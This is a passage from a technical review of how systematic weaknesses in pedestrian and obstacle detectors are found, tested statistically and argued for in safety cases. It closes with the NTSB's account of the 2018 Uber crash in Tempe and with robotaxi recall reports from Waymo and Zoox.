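where a and b are the observed error rates with and without the label, and p and q are the shares of correct labels in those two groups. In the example this gives (0.189 × 0.98 − 0.028 × 0.4) / 0.58, or 30 per cent again. They estimate p and q by checking 60 images per value by hand. If p + q is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information, and the program discards the slice.

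The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but a dark and blurred figure is hard for both. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the mistakes are sometimes related and derived extra terms for this case. They left these terms out of the search because estimating them takes too much manual work.

### What the search found

The workflow's first test on real photographs used CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 pictures of celebrities, with its human labels as the correct answers. A general image classifier recognised that the picture showed a person in 94.4 per cent of cases. The seven highest-ranked slices all involved hats, apparently because the classifier often mistook the hat for the main object.

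According to the human labels, the error rate for women in hats was 69 per cent. CLIP's labels gave 38 per cent before the correction and 61 per cent after it. For people in hats without beards, the corrected rate was too high, at 69 per cent when the true rate was 51 per cent. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider overestimates safer than underestimates. That is reasonable when the aim is to find weaknesses, but a team would need better labels before using such a rate in a safety argument.

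They then examined how well three networks recognised pedestrians in driving and railway images. This table shows the worst of the five highest-ranked slices for each:

| Dataset | Share of pedestrians in the slice | Corrected error rate | Implied overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (roads) | 14.2% | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| Cityscapes (roads) | 9.2% | 10.5% | 1.5% |
| RailSem19 (railways) | 8.1% | 100% | 54% |

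Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the road results, and age recurred in the railway results. The railway finding is the least reliable, because only 42 per cent of the people whom CLIP labelled "young" in RailSem19 were young, and the figures for another slice imply an overall error rate of 64 per cent instead of 54. Gannamaneni and colleagues also removed pedestrians who appeared very small, because size would have dominated the search. That made other factors easier to see, but the results provide little information about distant people.

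The search cannot find a dimension that is not on its list, but the list can be much longer than the domain model because labeling another property with CLIP takes little effort. A team could try 200 candidates and add to the model only those that turn out to matter. Most of the effort would go into manual checks, since 200 candidates with two values each would require 24,000 checks.

### Searches that propose new conditions

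Other programs need no list. They group images by their embeddings, the numbers a network uses to represent them, and look for groups with many errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three such programs on the CelebA pictures. Spotlight's top group contained 4,050 pictures with an error rate of 92 per cent, but Spotlight doesn't describe its groups, and the researchers could not work out what made this one distinctive. DOMINO put 64 per cent of all misses into its top group, which was too mixed to suggest a remedy. SVM-FD produced a description that mentioned hats.

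None of the groups overlapped much with the worst slices according to the human labels. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the three programs, because those slices used only the nine listed dimensions. As Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge, a group that shared some new condition would also have overlapped little.

Embeddings may also omit a condition that causes errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages deep networks to ignore irrelevant variation. If a network's embedding leaves out glare, for example, pictures with and without glare will not form separate groups, even if glare causes errors.

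*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids embeddings by using classifiers that first predict named concepts and then derive the answer from them. It groups errors by which concepts the classifier got wrong, so the explanation comes from the classifier's own calculation. But the method requires this special kind of classifier, and a condition would be hard to identify if it didn't affect any of the concepts in a recognisable way.

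*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to automating what an expert auditor does. In this program, developed at Apple, a language model lists likely difficulties from a description of the task, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model also describes a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each hypothesis. The program keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and the result for cars largely hidden by trees was inconclusive because there were too few of them.

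To evaluate the program, three experts defined 21 kinds of object-detection failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these and to a similar set for image segmentation. The program's 102 hypotheses covered 90 per cent of the experts' detection failures, and 74 per cent of the hypotheses were relevant. A rival method that combines individual tags produced 3,666 slices, which covered 71 per cent of the failures, but only 36 per cent of the slices were relevant. A sentence can specify that a person is in front of a bicycle, a detail that is lost when an image is only tagged "bicycle" and "occluded".

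These results don't show that the program can find conditions that experts have missed. Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the experts' categories with the correct answer, so the benchmark contained no unknown failures to find. A language model also judged which hypotheses were relevant. A separate measure was the share of correct examples among the ten best matches for each failure. The language model's list alone scored 0.62, the hypotheses from the images alone scored 0.21, and both together scored 0.73. Most of the success therefore came from general knowledge about what makes images difficult, which experts also contribute.

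### Failures that the images do not contain

Searching existing images cannot reveal a failure that none of them shows, so if the test set has no wheelchair users, no group of errors will involve wheelchairs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues were particularly concerned that auditors would overlook rare subsets with high error rates. Missing labels can also hide failures. If both the annotators and the detector miss a half-hidden child, the program counts the result as correct.

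*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptAttack, which uses a text-to-image model to generate the missing images from written descriptions and then runs the classifier on them. Because the number of possible descriptions grows exponentially, PromptAttack uses combinatorial testing to choose among them. It found new systematic errors in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. A team could use the same method to test a classifier on a wheelchair user at dusk without waiting for a camera to record one.

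Someone still has to include wheelchairs in the descriptions, so PromptAttack is more useful for rare conditions than for ones nobody has thought of. Wiesbrock and Großmann object that PromptAttack takes the training data and their distribution as given and cannot reveal weaknesses hidden in those assumptions. Gannamaneni and colleagues add that generated images may differ from real ones in ways that bias the result. Teams should therefore confirm failures on photographs where they can.

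### From a cluster to a cause

A group of errors can also be named after the wrong condition. Suppose most of the backlit images come from one wide street, where the children stand farther from the camera. Distance could then explain the misses, and the significance test would give the same result.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing similar cases. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Density and race were not significantly associated with misses.

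*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023), from Gannamaneni's group, proposes matching each image that has the named property with a similar image that lacks it. If the difference in performance is much smaller among the matched images, the property is probably not the reason for the original difference. In the example, the team would match each image of a backlit child with one of a child at the same distance without backlight. If the gap fell from 28 percentage points to three, the team should look into distance, or into whatever distinguishes the images that had no match. But matching can only account for properties that the comparison captures.

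A controlled experiment changes one property and keeps the rest fixed. In the Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, researchers used the driving simulator CARLA to move a pedestrian around an otherwise unchanged scene and measured how well a network recognised the pedestrian at each position. The network did better when the pedestrian was closer, but the results were not symmetrical. Distance could not explain the asymmetry, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the contrast between the pedestrian and the background.

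Edited photographs allow the same kind of test. An engineer could take 20 pictures in which the detector finds the child and insert a parked van that hides half of her. If occlusion raises the miss rate to 40 per cent, the detector will miss her in about eight of the edited pictures. Since everything else is the same, 20 pairs give clear evidence of an effect that would take about 400 ordinary photographs to detect. The detector might be reacting to the edges of the inserted van, so the engineer should also insert the van beside the child, without covering her, as a control.

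The experiment shows that a property can cause misses in these scenes, but not how often the property occurs on the road. A simulated or edited effect may also be stronger or weaker than the real one.

### Adding backlight to the model

If such tests confirm that backlight causes the misses, a separate dimension, "backlight: no, yes", fits the finding better than splitting "day" into high and low sun, because low sun matters mainly when it is behind the person, and headlights can have the same effect at night. The team should therefore not add a constraint that rules out backlight at night.

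The new dimension doubles the number of cells to 23,040 and adds 54 pairs, two for each of the 27 values in the other ten dimensions. If none of the existing 21 tests includes backlight, the team needs at least five more, one for each street condition. Tests with the sun at several angles would show whether "yes" is too coarse. The eight misses among the other 360 images may share another factor, so the team should examine them too.

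The model now also needs a frequency for backlight. If 25 per cent of cases on the road are backlit, instead of the 10 per cent in the test images, the cell's miss rate rises from 5 to 9.2 per cent.

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, distinguish a confirmed performance gap from a data gap, where there are too few data for a reliable estimate. If the requirement is a miss rate of at most 5 per cent, 12 misses in 40 backlit images would confirm a performance gap, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 47 per cent. One miss in ten images of dense fog would give an interval from 0.3 to 45 per cent, so the team would need more images before deciding. Moustafa and colleagues propose generating synthetic images for the gaps, adding them to the real training data, retraining and testing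 again. They also feed the results back into the requirements.

Knowing the condition can make retraining more effective. After finding that detectors performed poorly on bicycles partly hidden by a person, Zhang and colleagues gave images of such bicycles more weight in training. The detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent after further training on all the bicycle images without the extra weight.

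The team would need to check the pedestrian detector's improvement on backlit photographs that were not used to find the problem or retrain the network. It would also have to search the other cells again, because retraining can introduce new weaknesses there.

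## Statistical testing and the size of the remaining risk

A team can discover that backlight causes misses, add backlight to the domain model and retrain the detector, and still not know how often the detector will miss somebody on the road. That rate depends on how often each condition occurs, and test engineers disagree about whether a test set has to reflect those frequencies.

Gladisch and colleagues want the tests to include every relevant combination of conditions, and they care about individual results rather than averages. They would count a detector missing a child on an icy street at night as a finding, however rare such scenes are. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that a learned classifier will always make some mistakes, and that nobody can correct them individually the way a programmer corrects a line of code. In his view, only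 statistics over many tests can establish whether the classifier is good enough. He calls the results of combinatorial testing "not valid" without statistical information about the environment where the system will work.

### Two testers and one classifier

In Wiesbrock's example, a supplier promises German customers a program that tells dogs from cats with 90 per cent accuracy. The program recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Two testers each try it on 1,000 photographs, but they choose different proportions of cats and dogs.

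| Photographs | Dogs | Cats | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| As in Germany (about three dogs to four cats) | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The second tester would reject a program that keeps its promise. Either tester could get the right answer by weighting the two recognition rates by how common the animals are:

3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%.

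The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. The first tester has only 100 dogs, so the corrected figure has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if dogs and cats were in the right proportions. Weighting also requires tests in every cell that occurs reasonably often, and a pairwise suite for the pedestrian model has tests in only 21 of the 9,216 permitted cells.

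Wiesbrock and Großmann think such unrepresentative mixtures are why combinatorial selections failed to reproduce the developers' figures for their object detector. Their second experiment used a classifier of pedestrians' attributes, for which the developers' accuracy figure was about 95.5 per cent. Selecting evenly across the ontology gave a significantly different figure. Matching the frequency of each label brought the result much closer to the developers' figure, and it hardly mattered whether the frequencies came from the dataset or from the researchers' own estimates. Modelling how the labels depend on each other brought it closer still.

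Both experiments use the developers' figure as the correct answer, and in the second the test images came from the training data. They show that a selection with the right frequencies can reproduce an average over a known collection, but not that the average would hold on a street. Wiesbrock and Großmann also did not report how many distinct weaknesses each selection exposed, although combinatorial testing is meant to expose them.

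Combinatorial testing looks for failures, while representative testing estimates how often they will occur in operation. The dispute over partition testing involved the same two aims. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a child on a snowy street at night, and the detector always misses her. A random sample of 3,000 encounters has a 74 per cent chance of containing no such scene, whereas a three-way suite includes one by design. But these misses add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and the suite's results don't show how small that contribution is.

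Wiesbrock's "not valid" therefore fits the suite's pass rate but is too strong for the individual failures, which a team can act on, as Zhang and colleagues did with partly hidden bicycles. Sahu and Carlan favour covering critical inputs because they consider it infeasible to test on data that include all potential real-world situations.

Wiesbrock also gives an example in which an average conceals too high a risk for one group. A train is allowed to fail to detect at most one person in 100 million. It fails to detect one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly one in 100 million and the system appears to pass. Wiesbrock requires the limit to hold for each group separately, and the tester would restrict the model to one group at a time. The more groups a team treats this way, the closer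 representative testing comes to testing every combination.

### Building a probabilistically extended ontology

To test representatively, a team needs the frequency of every cell, but the pedestrian model has 11,520 cells, too many to look up. Wiesbrock addresses this with a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), which assigns each cell a probability that a program calculates from a much smaller set of figures.

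The modeller starts with an ordinary ontology, which for a railway includes the weather, the wind and values such as "strong" or "weak". The ontology must not contain circular dependencies, so where two properties influence each other, the modeller looks for a common cause. For example, low sun and snow tend to occur together because both are more common in winter, so the modeller adds the season to the model.

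The marginal frequencies come next. They describe how often each value occurs regardless of everything else. The pedestrian model has 27 values in ten dimensions but needs only 17 figures, because the frequencies in each dimension add up to 1 and the last can be calculated from the others. Weather services publish many of these figures. For a continuous quantity such as wind speed, the modeller can enter a known type of distribution, and the program calculates how much of it falls in the range called "strong". If someone later splits that range, the program recalculates the frequencies.

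The modeller then describes the dependencies. Some are logical, such as the rule that it does not snow in warm weather. If it is cold 30 per cent of the time and snows 5 per cent of the time, drawing the two independently would produce warm weather with snow in 3.5 per cent of cases. With the rule, 5 per cent of cases are cold with snow, 25 per cent are cold without snow and 70 per cent are warm without snow. The overall frequencies of cold weather and snow stay the same.

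Other dependencies are only tendencies. For example, temperature usually rises until the afternoon and then falls, so the modeller draws a curve of this pattern. Many joint distributions match the known frequencies of temperatures and times of day, and the program finds the one closest to the curve by solving an optimal transport problem. A noise setting weakens the dependency so that a cold afternoon remains possible.

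These assumptions can matter as much as the frequencies themselves. If 30 per cent of encounters happen at night and 20 per cent have low contrast, the two conditions would occur together in 6 per cent of encounters if they were independent, but in 20 per cent if low contrast occurred only at night. A detector that misses 5 per cent of pedestrians under that combination and 0.1 per cent otherwise would have an overall miss rate of 0.39 per cent in the first case and 1.08 per cent in the second, although every marginal frequency is correct in both.

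The program uses the frequencies and dependencies to compute a Bayesian network, which gives the probability of each value given the values it depends on. To create a test, it draws a season, then a temperature that suits the season, then the precipitation, and so on until the cell is complete. It then picks concrete values within the cell, for instance 87 km/h for "fast", which covers 50 to 150 km/h. In the AI-LOK research project, engineers turned such tests into simulated railway scenes for an object detector.

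Wiesbrock's railway model is a demonstration. It uses equal probabilities in many places and ignores details such as cars slowing down near a crossing. The next step he names is a detailed trial on a real AI system and a comparison with conventional methods. Until then, the pedestrian experiment is the main evidence that estimated frequencies are good enough.

### When to stop testing

A PEON also gives the team a rule for ending the tests. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate the developers expect. The number of tests must be at least

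n = [a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₀ − p)²,

where a depends on the accepted risk of rejecting a good system and b on the accepted risk of passing a bad one. Take p₀ = 0.1 per cent and p = 0.05 per cent. If the team accepts a 20 per cent risk of rejecting the good system (a = 0.84) and a 5 per cent risk of passing the bad one (b = 1.64), it needs about 20,000 tests and can allow 12 failures.

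Choosing the permitted number of failures takes as much care as choosing the number of tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann's example uses 9,326 tests for a claimed failure rate of 5 per cent, plus or minus half a percentage point, and allows up to 513 failures. That is 5.5 per cent of the tests, so a system with a failure rate at the top of the claimed range would pass about half the time. Limiting that chance to 5 per cent would mean allowing only about 476 failures.

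A team need not test conditions in the proportions in which they occur, as long as it weights the results afterwards. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend choosing the number of tests in each cell deliberately, with more where the results vary most. The standard rule, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the number proportional to the cell's frequency times √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the failure rate in that cell. If a difficult condition makes up 2 per cent of encounters and has a miss rate of 5 per cent, against 0.1 per cent elsewhere, it should receive about 12 per cent of the tests. The team then needs about 35 per cent fewer tests than with proportional sampling to reach the same precision. Wiesbrock and Großmann print the rule without the square root, which would give the difficult condition 49 per cent of the tests and works out to be no more precise than proportional sampling.

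### What a missing dimension does to the result

All these calculations assume that the ontology covers the ODD completely. In the earlier example, half-hidden children made up 2 per cent of a cell, and the detector missed 40 per cent of them but only 1 per cent of the others, so the true miss rate for the cell was 1.78 per cent. If the ontology has no dimension for occlusion, the PEON assigns occlusion no probability, and how often half-hidden children appear in the tests depends on how somebody turns the cells into images.

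A simulator that shows only clear views will again produce 1 per cent, and photographs from an archive in which only 0.5 per cent of the children are half hidden will produce 1.2 per cent. If the limit is 1.5 per cent, the detector will pass in both cases given enough tests, although it should fail. Weighting cannot correct this, because the weights apply to listed cells, and how much of a child is hidden varies within a cell.

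Wiesbrock admits that modellers with realistic resources can hardly refine an ontology systematically until every cell is uniform, and he recommends making the model as fine as possible. He also suggests showing simulated scenes to future users and asking whether anything is missing. This is still expert analysis, but watching a simulated crossing may remind people of more than reading a list does.

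### What 3,000 clean tests show

A team whose detector passes every test can calculate an upper limit for its failure rate. If the detector fails with probability p in each independent test, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests with no failures, it is 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, the team would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. At 99 per cent confidence the limit is 4.6/n, and a single failure raises the 95 per cent limit to about 4.7/n.

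Running 3,000 tests instead of the 20,000 calculated earlier is equally strict with bad systems, but it rejects most of the good ones. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure.

The bound also depends on several assumptions, and the easiest to violate is that the tests are independent. At ten images per second, a camera records 3,000 images in five minutes, but these may show only 20 different people. If the detector finds a person in one image, it will probably find the same person a tenth of a second later. Counting people instead of images gives 20 tests and a bound of 14 per cent.

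The tests must also be a random sample of the encounters the claim covers. Someone has to recognise every failure, which is difficult if the annotators overlook the same half-hidden child as the detector. The system must also stay the same throughout testing. A team that finds a failure, retrains the network and continues the count has tested two different systems. If it reruns the same images until they all pass, it has no valid bound for either system.

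Such a demonstration quickly becomes infeasible as requirements get stricter. Showing that a system meets Wiesbrock's limit of one missed person in 100 million would take about 300 million independent encounters without a miss.

### Sampling the road instead of the model

A random sample of real encounters can include conditions that nobody has listed, in about the proportions in which they occur. Among 3,000 random encounters from the cell with the half-hidden children, about 60 would involve a half-hidden child. The detector would miss about 24 of these children and 29 of the others. With these 53 misses, the team would estimate a miss rate close to the true 1.78 per cent, even if it had never considered occlusion.

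The zero-failure bound therefore also covers unknown triggering events, but only if the sample comes from actual operation. Recordings from one city in summer are weak evidence about driving in a northern winter. Engineers also tend to delete recordings they consider unusable, which may include images washed out by low sun. Before release, a team can only approximate operation by driving test cars where and when it expects customers to drive. Data gathered after release can correct the sample.

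Even a perfect sample of 3,000 encounters has only a 3 per cent chance of including a condition that occurs once in 100,000. The bound covers such conditions by limiting the misses they cause together to 0.1 per cent of encounters, but this still allows up to 10,000 misses a year for a manufacturer whose cars meet ten million pedestrians a year. The bound also gives the same weight to missing a pedestrian on the far pavement as to missing one directly in front of the car.

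*CIT4DNN* (2024) is a compromise between sampling and combinatorial coverage. It applies combinatorial testing to the latent space of a generative model, the set of numbers from which the model constructs an image. The dimensions of this space come from data, so the tests can vary a property that no expert listed, if the model has learned it. The method aims for diverse and rare inputs, so it is better suited to finding failures than to estimating how often they occur.

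### Estimating how often new conditions will appear

The same random recordings can help a team judge how much its list of conditions still lacks. The method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of conditions that have appeared exactly once.

Let condition i occur in a scene with probability pᵢ. After n independent scenes, the probability that it has not yet appeared is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of new conditions in the next scene is therefore

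Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The probability that condition i has appeared exactly once is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, since its single appearance could have been in any of the n scenes. Adding this up over all conditions and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term. For rare conditions this factor is almost 1, and common conditions contribute almost nothing to either sum. The number of conditions seen exactly once, divided by the number of scenes, therefore estimates the probability that the next scene will contain a condition not seen before.

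If annotators have described 10,000 random scenes and 12 conditions occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 0.12 per cent of further scenes (12/10,000, or roughly one in 830) should show a new condition. The capture–recapture calculation for experts' lists estimates how many conditions are missing, whereas Good–Turing estimates how often missing conditions will turn up. There could be many of them. A single condition that occurred in 0.12 per cent of scenes would almost certainly have appeared among the 10,000, but 1,200 conditions that each occur once in a million scenes would add up to the same share.

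Like the zero-failure bound, the estimate requires independent scenes from an environment that does not change. It also depends on how finely the annotators categorise what they see. If they record each make of mobility scooter separately, many conditions will occur only once, but if they label everybody "person", hardly any will. A half-hidden child labelled "pedestrian" does not count as new. With only 12 conditions that occur once, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 30 per cent in either direction.

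The estimate also does not reflect severity. One of the new conditions may be a harmless advertising balloon and another a person lying in the road. To turn the 0.12 per cent into a risk estimate, the team has to know how the detector performs in the new conditions. If it missed 40 per cent of pedestrians in them, they would add about 0.05 percentage points to the miss rate. In the worst case, where it missed them all, they would add 0.12 points.

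### When the model itself may be wrong

Safety engineers justify releasing a system with a safety argument, also called an assurance argument, which connects a claim to its evidence and assumptions. One assumption might be that the domain model is adequate, and doubt about that can outweigh all the test evidence.

Let the team be 95 per cent confident in its model. This is a degree of belief, not a result of statistics. If the model is adequate, the tests limit the failure probability to 0.1 per cent. If it isn't, they provide no limit, and a cautious assessor has to allow for a failure every time:

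0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

Another million clean tests from the same model could reduce the first term almost to zero, but the total would still be 5 per cent. Greater confidence in the model would reduce the total much more, to about 1.1 per cent at 99 per cent confidence and about 0.2 per cent at 99.9 per cent.

Nobody expects a detector to fail every time just because its model lacks a dimension, but the team needs evidence for a lower figure. If independent evidence limits the failure probability to 5 per cent even when the model is inadequate, the total becomes

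0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%.

This weak second limit reduces the total by a factor of almost fifteen. By the zero-failure formula, 59 random encounters on real roads without a miss would support the limit at 95 per cent confidence. A simulation built from the same ten dimensions would not support it, because the simulation would be wrong for the same reason as the first set of tests.

The calculation treats the limits of 0.1 and 5 per cent as firm, although each has its own statistical uncertainty. This matters little for the first limit, because the tests make much higher rates very improbable. A detector with a failure rate of 1 per cent would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing 3,000 tests. Nothing comparable limits the failure rate if the model is wrong, so it is worth adding more encounters to the 59.

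The weakest figure is the 95 per cent itself. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, note that several researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument, but these need reliable confidence values for its parts, and the values involve subjective judgement. They prefer to examine each claim for four levels of uncertainty, which they take from the economist Sheila Dow. In the case of the pedestrian detector:

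| Level | Source of uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world | Whether the detector misses the next pedestrian |
| 2 | Limited statistical confidence | The limit of 0.1% after 3,000 tests |
| 3 | Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | Whether the test scenes resemble those on the road |
| 4 | Lack of knowledge about the structure of the problem | Whether the model lacks a dimension |

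Burton and Herd use the term "assurance gap" for the difference between the estimated failure rate and the rate in operation, and consider this gap particularly sensitive to levels 3 and 4. More tests reduce uncertainty at level 2. At level 4, engineers can no longer get reliable figures and have to rely mainly on qualitative judgement. The 5.1 per cent is therefore better read as an illustration of how much the assumption matters than as a measurement.

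They apply this to the claim that a pedestrian detector's input space is sufficiently well defined. Because people can define a pedestrian only qualitatively, they see a danger of severe uncertainty, or even ignorance, about relevant characteristics. One of their remedies is to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. A wheelchair user would then count as an obstacle even if the model has no value for wheelchairs. They also suggest restricting the environment and continuing to collect evidence during operation.

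### Acceptance criteria and combined evidence

A team needs an acceptance criterion to judge whether 0.35 per cent is good enough. According to Burton and Herd, ISO 21448 requires one for each safety goal, and developers then divide it among subsystems such as perception. The criterion can be a number, such as an acceptable accident rate. The standard also introduces validation targets, measurable values that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. The standard's general aim is to find as many triggering conditions as possible and leave few hazardous ones unknown.

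The criterion in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) is that the system must correctly handle a sufficient share of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions about the environment, with each input weighted by its probability in operation. For the dogs and cats, this share is 90.7 per cent. Burton stresses that nobody can know these probabilities perfectly for a system as complex as an automated car. Testers therefore measure a simpler rate that counts every test equally, and the reliability of that rate depends on which tests they choose. Burton wants tests that represent the input space and can also detect failures, so he takes neither side in the dispute over combinatorial testing.

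He sorts the evidence for a safety argument into four categories and considers each insufficient by itself. The first is direct measurement of the failure rate. The second is the examination of particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to noise or errors that cluster under one condition. The third is measures in operation, including plausibility checks and comparison with radar. The fourth is design measures, such as better training data or a narrower operating domain.

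These categories of evidence support each other. If the camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and a radar check catches 90 per cent of those misses, the system misses 0.1 per cent. A team can demonstrate the camera's 1 per cent limit with 299 clean tests, instead of the 3,000 needed to demonstrate 0.1 per cent directly, but it must also demonstrate the radar's 90 per cent. Burton wants the effectiveness of such checks argued separately for each class of error. If heavy rain caused most of the camera's misses and also weakened the radar, the 90 per cent would not hold for most of those misses. The second category of evidence can reveal such a common cause, which an average failure rate would not show.

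In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a publicly available specification for AI in cars. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) summarises it as covering unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI components. The specification supplements ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 and gives general guidance on system architecture. Thomas and Conrad add that engineers still have to design the architecture around the hazards and failure modes of each application.

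Railways are an example of how hard it is to set a numerical limit for acceptable risk. European rules allow three ways of setting the limit: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad find no generally accepted code for safety-critical machine learning, and existing driverless metros run in protected surroundings, unlike trains on open track. A human driver might serve as the reference, but estimates of human performance differ widely. One simple estimate is one error in a thousand hours, which would set a demanding standard. Yet recent studies suggest that drivers can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they see the obstacle too late.

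The German research project safe.trAIn settled on an explicit estimate of a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand, meaning that the system may fail in at most one of a hundred cases in which it is needed. A random sample of 299 such cases without a failure would be enough to show this at 95 per cent confidence. Thomas and Conrad also propose dividing the ODD into many small domains and verifying each one. Showing that each of 50 domains meets the same limit would take about 15,000 tests without a failure, and the team would have to know where to draw the boundaries between them.

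## What operation reveals after release

On the road, a system also meets conditions that its developers left out of the model and the tests. Investigators or manufacturers publish accounts of some of the resulting failures. None of the accounts below includes the developers' domain model, so the defect that each failure illustrates must be inferred from the system's behavior.

### The Tempe crash

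The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car had not been released as a product and had a human operator on board, but it was driving in ordinary traffic.

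The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the two |
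| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It treated anything in the class "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It therefore never detected that she was crossing.

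The car had enough time to stop. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits. The software classified the situation as an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay that Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that it planned only a gradual slowdown, because the design did not allow hard braking just to soften a collision. The NTSB gives the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

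According to the NTSB, the system's design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. This resembles a wrong constraint that people cross only at crosswalks. The constraint was not absolute, since the software could predict a crossing elsewhere for somebody it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. "Person pushing a bicycle" may also have been a missing value. But the misclassification had such serious consequences because of how the software predicted paths. Even an object of unknown class would have warranted braking if the software had kept track of the object's movement.

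After the crash, Uber made three changes that do not depend on recognising a person with a bicycle. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's class changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when it cannot avoid a collision. It also left Volvo's built-in emergency braking available during automated driving.

It is less clear whether jaywalking was an unknown triggering event for Uber. The NTSB criticises the company for failing to manage the "anticipated" risk of its system's limitations, which suggests that Uber knew about some of them. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

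### Smoke, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Manufacturers report recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For a robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet, a recall usually means a software update. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo and Zoox left it empty or marked it "not reported" in all five filings discussed here, so the best evidence of the cause is the description of the defect, the chronology and the remedy.

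Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty robotaxi that drove into a fire scene on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke obscured the scene, and there were no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox found no similar events. By 15 July, it had released new software to all 105 affected vehicles. Zoox says the software "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke.

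The design therefore included smoke in some form. The most likely defect is a value too coarse to distinguish thin smoke from dense smoke, like "haze or fog: yes" in the pedestrian model. A wrong constraint is also possible, if the designers assumed that firefighters always put out cones.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo writes that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The fault may have been in perception for some cars and in planning for others.

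Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

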